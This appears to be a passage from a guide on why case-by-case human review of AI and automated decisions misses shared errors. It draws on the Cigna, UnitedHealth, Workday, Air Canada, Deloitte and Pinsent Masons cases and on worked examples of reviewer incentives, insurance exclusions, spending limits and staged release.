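Cigna disputes this account. It says the software is a simple tool that matches codes to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that it doesn't use AI. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let some of the patients' claims proceed and dismissed others.

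The doctors allegedly exercised no medical judgement, but each refusal had a doctor's name on it, so an approval record would show full human involvement. An auditor who opened one refused claim might find nothing wrong, since the codes might really not match. The alarmingly short time per claim shows up only when someone divides the review hours by the number of refusals.

#### UnitedHealth

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued, alleging that the insurer used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only to help guide care, not to make coverage decisions.

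In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurer had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the court could consider whether the insurer had kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's coverage rules.

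A promise of human review can therefore create liability that an insurer wouldn't otherwise have. The same could happen to the invented lender if its website told applicants that "an experienced officer considers every application" but the software decided most of them alone.

The families also alleged that only about 0.2% of customers appealed refusals, and that more than 90% of the appealed refusals were reversed. Even if both figures are right, they don't show that 90% of all refusals were wrong. Out of 100,000 refusals, 200 patients would appeal and at least 180 would win, but those who appealed would probably have stronger cases than average. The appeals wouldn't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were mistakes, but they would still have given an insurer reason to check a random sample of them.

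Colorado's new act would probably not have changed how these cases went. It exempts most health insurers from its main requirements because federal health-privacy law already covers them, and it leaves existing legal claims unchanged.

#### Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is about software that many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer turned him down. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability, and points to rejections that arrived within an hour or in the middle of the night. Workday denies this and says its customers control their own hiring decisions.

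In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because Mobley had alleged that they handed its software the job of rejecting some candidates. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Their common question was whether Workday's recommendations put older applicants at a disadvantage, but neither ruling found that they did.

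If the software has such an effect, recruiters at one employer may never see it, because they see only their own applicants. Workday could in principle compare results across thousands of employers. An employer that buys such software should ask the vendor for results by group and then check its own, because its applicants and settings may differ from other employers'.

An employer also can't simply pass the risk to the vendor. In Colorado, courts will divide fault for unlawful discrimination between developers and users according to each one's share. The act also voids most contract terms that would make one party cover the other's liability for the other's own discrimination. A vendor isn't liable for uses it neither intended nor advertised, so an employer that uses a scheduling tool to rank job candidates may bear the whole risk.

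### Checks outside the case queue

#### Group statistics

Someone who doesn't handle individual cases should compare results by group, for instance every three months. They need separate figures for what the software recommended, what reviewers decided and what changed on appeal. In the invented example, comparing only the final results would have shown a gap but not that the recruiters had caused it. The employer would then have blamed the software, and updating it would not have helped.

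The employer also needs to know each applicant's group, and the law may limit how it can collect and use that information. Before it starts, it should get legal advice and decide how large a gap between groups will lead to an investigation. It should also keep the data away from recruiters. Small gaps will appear and disappear by chance, especially if the employer compares many groups.

#### Legal review of the policy

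A lawyer should review the rules that the software and reviewers apply, since reviewers usually have no power to change them. For each rule, the lawyer can ask what it is supposed to achieve, what evidence shows that it works, and whether another rule would work as well with a smaller gap in outcomes between groups.

Suppose the employer stops counting parental leave as time out of work, and as a result 10 more applicants from group A and 60 more from group B pass. The pass rates rise to 61% and 51%, and their ratio rises to 0.84, which is above four-fifths. A gap of ten percentage points remains, so the employer still needs to justify the rest of the rule. It also needs to check that the people it now passes do the job as well as the others.

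As part of the review, somebody should also compare the promises about human review in contracts, letters and websites with what reviewers do on an ordinary day.

#### Records of reasons

Colorado's act requires companies to keep, for at least three years, the records that show their compliance. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft that the adopted rules replaced, gives "internal standards or policies" as an example of a reason that is too vague and "credit score and length of employment" as one that is specific enough. Under the draft, a company that couldn't explain how the software had influenced a refusal would not have complied with the act.

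The draft also required companies to describe the role of any human reviewer accurately. In one of its examples, an employer explains that the software's score counted equally with scores from the staff who interviewed the candidate. Writing an accurate description of its own process can help any organisation notice, before a case reaches court, that its human review consists of an employee looking at the result for a few seconds.

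Records should give reasons from a fixed list as well as in free text, so that someone can count how often each reason is used. A single refusal for an "unclear career path" means little, but if recruiters give that reason for 40 applicants from group B and 5 from group A, somebody should read all 45 files together.

#### A route for appeals

An appeal should go to someone who did not make the first decision, can look at new evidence and has the power to change the result. But appeals alone won't correct a gap between groups, and may widen it. In the hiring example, recruiters refused 400 applicants from group A and 550 from group B. If 40 of those refused from group A and 10 from group B appeal, and half of each group's appeals succeed, group A then has 620 passes and group B has 455. The ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.73, even though the employer treated every appeal alike.

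The employer can reduce this effect by making appeals easy and reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. When an appeal succeeds because a rule was wrong, the employer should also reopen the other refusals under that rule, whether or not those applicants appealed.

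## Commercial risk that case-by-case review misses

An answer can be accurate and lawful and still cost a firm a lot of money. Suppose a wholesaler uses a language model to draft replies to customers, and an employee approves each reply before it goes out. A café asks whether it can have the same price next time. The draft reads, "Yes, we're happy to keep you at $40 a box." The employee checks that the café pays $40 a box now and approves the reply.

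She has asked whether the answer is right, but not what it commits the wholesaler to. The reply sets no end date or quantity limit. If the wholesaler's own costs rise by $6 a box and the café then orders 2,000 boxes, keeping the promise will cost an extra $12,000.

### What the reviewer doesn't see

The employee could hardly have asked the second question, because her screen shows only the café's message and the draft. She is missing four things:

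- Contract terms. The café's contract may let the wholesaler raise prices every January, and the reply may give that right away.
- Confidentiality duties. If the draft adds that a nearby hotel pays the same price, this may be true and still break a promise to the hotel.
- Total exposure. Her colleagues may have made the same offer to 300 other cafés this week.
- The same error in other cases. If the model misread the price list, she sees one wrong reply and has no reason to suspect hundreds.

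LexBlog calls this a "scope illusion", in which people believe they are reviewing a whole decision but see only a summary. The wholesaler could fix the first two gaps by putting the contract on the screen. The other two, like the gap between groups of job applicants, show up only when somebody adds up the results across files.

Commercial mistakes can also stay hidden for years. In an article on legal AI by Goodman, David Howorth of the contract software company Avvoka points out that a plausible clause that is wrong for the deal looks like proper work, so it is harder to spot than an invented court case, which is fairly easy to find once someone looks. Alex Smith of the software company iManage adds that opponents check court filings, but a contract may go untested until something goes wrong. The best-known losses therefore come mostly from mistakes that an outsider could check.

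### A refund rule at Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt booked a flight that day, flew the next, and later asked the airline to refund the difference between the fare paid and the reduced fare.

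Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The airline also referred to its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never filed them. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

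Both sides accepted that Moffatt was not chatting with an employee, so nobody checked the chatbot's answer before Moffatt relied on it. A reviewer with the airline's bereavement page open would have caught the mistake. An employee would also have caught it, more cheaply, by putting a few dozen common questions to the chatbot, comparing the answers with the airline's own pages, and repeating this whenever the chatbot or the pages changed.

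An employee looked at the case in February 2023, admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The decision doesn't mention anyone counting how many other passengers had received the same answer, although that number mattered far more to the airline than one refund.

### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte's report, dated July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000.

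Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter of 2 September. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Just before publication, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte (2025) accepted in an apology of 14 October that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". These accounts can both be true if someone checked the footnotes but not in the way the firm's rules required.

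A reviewer could have caught the errors only by looking up every reference and opening the judgment. Nobody did, perhaps because formatting citations sounds like clerical work. According to Newsday (2025), Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, drew attention to the errors.

DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) includes a note about "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", and the department said the substance of the review still stood. But the department had paid for independent assurance, which is of little use unless people trust it. Anyone who finds an invented source in such a report will reasonably question the rest.

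### Invented law in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools.

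Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In the US lawyer cases where a court ordered a payment, the median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

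#### Three lawyers and one rule

The High Court of Justice's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) shows in unusual detail how such an error gets past several people. In March 2026 a judge in London asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what power the court had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI tool the firm was piloting. The tool invented the text of a rule that gave the court this power. Its answers repeatedly included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website, which the solicitor apparently didn't do.

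The partner in charge took the quoted rule at face value and replied that the documents looked "good to go". The senior associate then gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it. She had once searched for such a power and found none, but she assumed her junior colleague had found something she had missed. Neither knew that AI had helped write the letter. The judge looked up the rule and found that it dealt with who may make an application.

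Two senior lawyers had therefore reviewed the letter, but neither had opened the rule it quoted. That would have taken a few minutes.

Pinsent Masons' second letter made things worse by presenting the invented text as a summary of several real provisions, an explanation the judge found "impossible to accept". He wrote that if the firm had given the true reason and apologised, he might have taken no further action beyond making sure that the clients didn't bear the cost. Instead, the clients moved to another firm for the application, and Pinsent Masons paid their extra costs and reported itself to its regulator. The judge publicly criticised the firm and the two senior lawyers. He made no final findings about any of the three, and the junior solicitor gave no evidence.

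Other lawyers have corrected the wrong thing. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes one, the chair of his firm's subcommittee on AI, who learned that the quotations in his filing weren't real. He removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases, and a court ordered him to pay $2,500.

A formal second check can fail too. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with more than 900 lawyers, told a judge in April 2026 that its staff had not followed its AI policies and that a secondary review had missed invented citations in a court filing. The opposing lawyers found them, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

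| | Did a person review it? | What they checked | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | No | Nothing | Comparing the answer with the airline's own page |
| Deloitte | Yes | The AI output, with some errors corrected | Looking up each reference and opening the judgment |
| Pinsent Masons | Yes, two senior lawyers | The letter, but not the rule it quoted | Opening the rule |

Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client had no need to give up. Software can flag a nonexistent case, but a needless concession looks like ordinary legal writing. To spot it, a lawyer has to know what the client wants and ask what the sentence commits the client to.

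### One mistake in 5,000 chats

Checking against a source also fails when the source is out of date. Suppose an online shop used to pay $100 to any customer whose parcel came late, but ended the offer in March, and nobody updated the policy sheet that both the chatbot and its reviewers use. The chatbot then promises $100 in 5,000 chats, which exposes the shop to $500,000 in claims.

A reviewer who checks one of these promises against the policy sheet will find that it matches and approve it, and so will a second reviewer using the same sheet.

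Now suppose the 5,000 wrong promises were unrelated, because the chatbot had misread a different order each time. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of such mistakes, every extra review reduces the exposure:

| Reviews of each chat | Unrelated mistakes | Same outdated policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| One | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Two | $80,000 | $500,000 |
| Three | $32,000 | $500,000 |

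These figures are upper limits, since some customers will never claim. If a fifth of them do, the outdated policy costs the shop $100,000.

One of the reviewers may remember that the offer has ended. Suppose she notices at the 200th chat. If she corrects only that reply, she saves the shop $100. If she also reports the problem and the shop corrects the sheet at once, the remaining 4,800 chats will be right as well, which saves up to another $480,000. Almost all of the possible savings depend on whether she can reach someone who can change the sheet.

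Average losses can hide the risk of many replies being wrong at once. Suppose two shops each handle 5,000 chats a month. In the first, every chat has a separate 1% chance of containing a wrong $100 promise, so the shop makes about 50 such promises a month, worth $5,000. In the second, there is a 1% chance each month that the policy sheet is wrong, which makes all 5,000 replies contain a wrong $100 promise. That shop loses nothing in most months but faces $500,000 in a bad one, so its average is also $5,000 a month. Its chance of at least one bad month in a year is about 11%. A rule that sends only large promises to a person won't help either shop, because every promise is for $100.

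Scientific publishing has a similar problem with errors that are small in each paper but large in total. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented citations. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them. The invented citations tended to credit scholars who were already prominent, a pattern an editor could not have seen from one invented reference in one paper.

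### What reviewers are paid for

A reviewer who suspects that the policy sheet is out of date has to stop work, find out who owns it and explain the problem. Many firms instead reward reviewers for working quickly. Suppose the shop pays reviewers $1.50 a chat. A reviewer who takes four minutes to check the order and the policy earns $22.50 an hour, while one who glances at each reply for 30 seconds earns $180. If the careful reviewer spends half an hour reporting the outdated sheet, she loses $11.25, even though her report may save the shop $480,000.

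Speed targets have much the same effect. A target of 40 chats an hour leaves 90 seconds for each, so reviewers who meet it can't spend four minutes checking each one. Their manager reports 5,000 approvals, all on time, but this figure doesn't measure whether the approvals were correct.

In *Does human review of AI decisions reduce risk?*, Proctor describes car makers whose staff each handle hundreds of AI-scored warranty claims a day, spend a few seconds on each and approve more than 99%. He gives no source for these figures, and his company sells training. If they are roughly right, the short time spent on each claim is a clearer warning than the approval rate, as in the allegations against Cigna.

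The shop would do better to pay reviewers by the hour and treat a useful report as part of the job. If it tests them with planted errors, some should involve a policy that has changed. Managers should be accountable for the money the shop pays out by mistake, as well as for the number of chats their teams approve.

### Insurance

Firms buy insurance for rare losses such as one of $500,000, but many insurers have been narrowing their cover for AI. In 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described growing interest in such exclusions. By November they were spreading through general liability policies and professional liability policies, which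 cover bad advice or bad work, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it, and that many companies have lost cover without knowing. Her company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, so she has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

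Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit cover for AI, while American insurers are concentrating on exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, warns that if a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer and policyholder may end up disputing the claim.

There is no settled rule that human review preserves insurance cover, so the wording of each policy matters. If a law firm's policy excludes losses "arising out of" AI and a partner approves a letter containing a legal rule the AI invented, the insurer could argue that the loss began with the AI. The firm could reply that it began with the partner's failure to check the letter, which is ordinary negligence. Like UnitedHealth's promise to its customers, a firm's statement to its insurer that staff check every answer can lead to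 a dispute if they don't.

The shop should also find out how its policy groups claims. Suppose the policy has a $10,000 deductible, which is the part of each claim that the shop pays itself. The insurer would pay nothing on 5,000 separate claims for $100, but it might pay up to $490,000 if the policy treats them as a single loss.

### When review costs more than it saves

Reviewing every chat may cost more than it saves, even when reviewers are careful. At $3 a chat, the shop would pay $15,000 a month. If the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to each other and cost $5,000 a month, reviewers who catch 60% of them save $3,000, a fifth of what the reviews cost. If the risk is an outdated policy sheet, reviewers may save nothing. Air Canada's entire C$812 payment would have covered about 270 reviews at C$3 each, and a busy airline's chatbot could have that many chats very quickly.

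This is a good argument against having people read thousands of routine replies. It is much weaker for court filings, where a lawyer can look up a rule in minutes and a mistake can lose the firm a client. A firm also can't drop a legally required review just because it loses money. Where the firm is free to choose, several other controls handle shared errors better.

#### Spending limits

Suppose the shop's chatbot handles 250 chats a day and normally promises about $1,000 in refunds. Once the day's total reaches $2,000, the shop could block further promises until a person has looked at them. If the outdated policy led the chatbot to promise $100 in every chat, it would reach the limit after 20 chats.

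A spending limit works only if the software can detect when it is giving money away. It would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot, which misdescribed a rule but made no payment.

#### Approved wording

A chatbot can answer questions about refunds, prices and deadlines with text that the policy's owner has approved, rather than composing its own. Air Canada's chatbot could have shown the relevant paragraph from the bereavement page. The wholesaler could approve one sentence about prices, such as "This price applies to orders placed before 31 March." But a mistake in approved wording reaches every customer who asks, so each text needs an owner and a date for its next check.

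#### Staged release

The shop could start with 50 chats and have someone who knows the current policy check every one. If the chatbot wrongly promised $100 in all 50, the shop could lose at most $5,000. The careful checks would cost $1,000 at $20 each, compared with $15,000 for a month of quick reviews. A test in January can't account for a policy change in March, so the shop should test the chatbot again whenever its policy changes.

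#### Reversible actions

The shop's chatbot might open a refund claim immediately but delay payment for a day, so that someone can stop it if claims suddenly rise. Promises are harder to undo because customers act on them. Moffatt flew the day after reading the answer from Air Canada's chatbot. The shop's chatbot should therefore tell customers that their claim has been received, and promise a refund only once the shop confirms that it owes one.

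People can then concentrate on the cases where they are most useful. Proctor suggests paying low-value warranty claims automatically while someone watches for unusual patterns, and giving staff several minutes to review each high-value or odd claim.

#### An owner for the total

One named person should know what the firm's AI has promised, to how many customers, and what it would cost to keep every promise. A weekly list is enough to start with. At the wholesaler, it might show that 300 cafés have an open-ended price of $40 a box. If each orders 500 boxes after costs rise by $6 a box, the wholesaler loses $900,000, far more than any reviewer approved.

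The owner needs the authority to stop the software, change the wording and call the lawyers or the insurer. When a customer complains about a wrong answer, the owner should first search the chat logs for everyone else who received the same answer. Air Canada could have done this search in February 2023, when its employee admitted the mistake to Moffatt, a year before the tribunal ruled.
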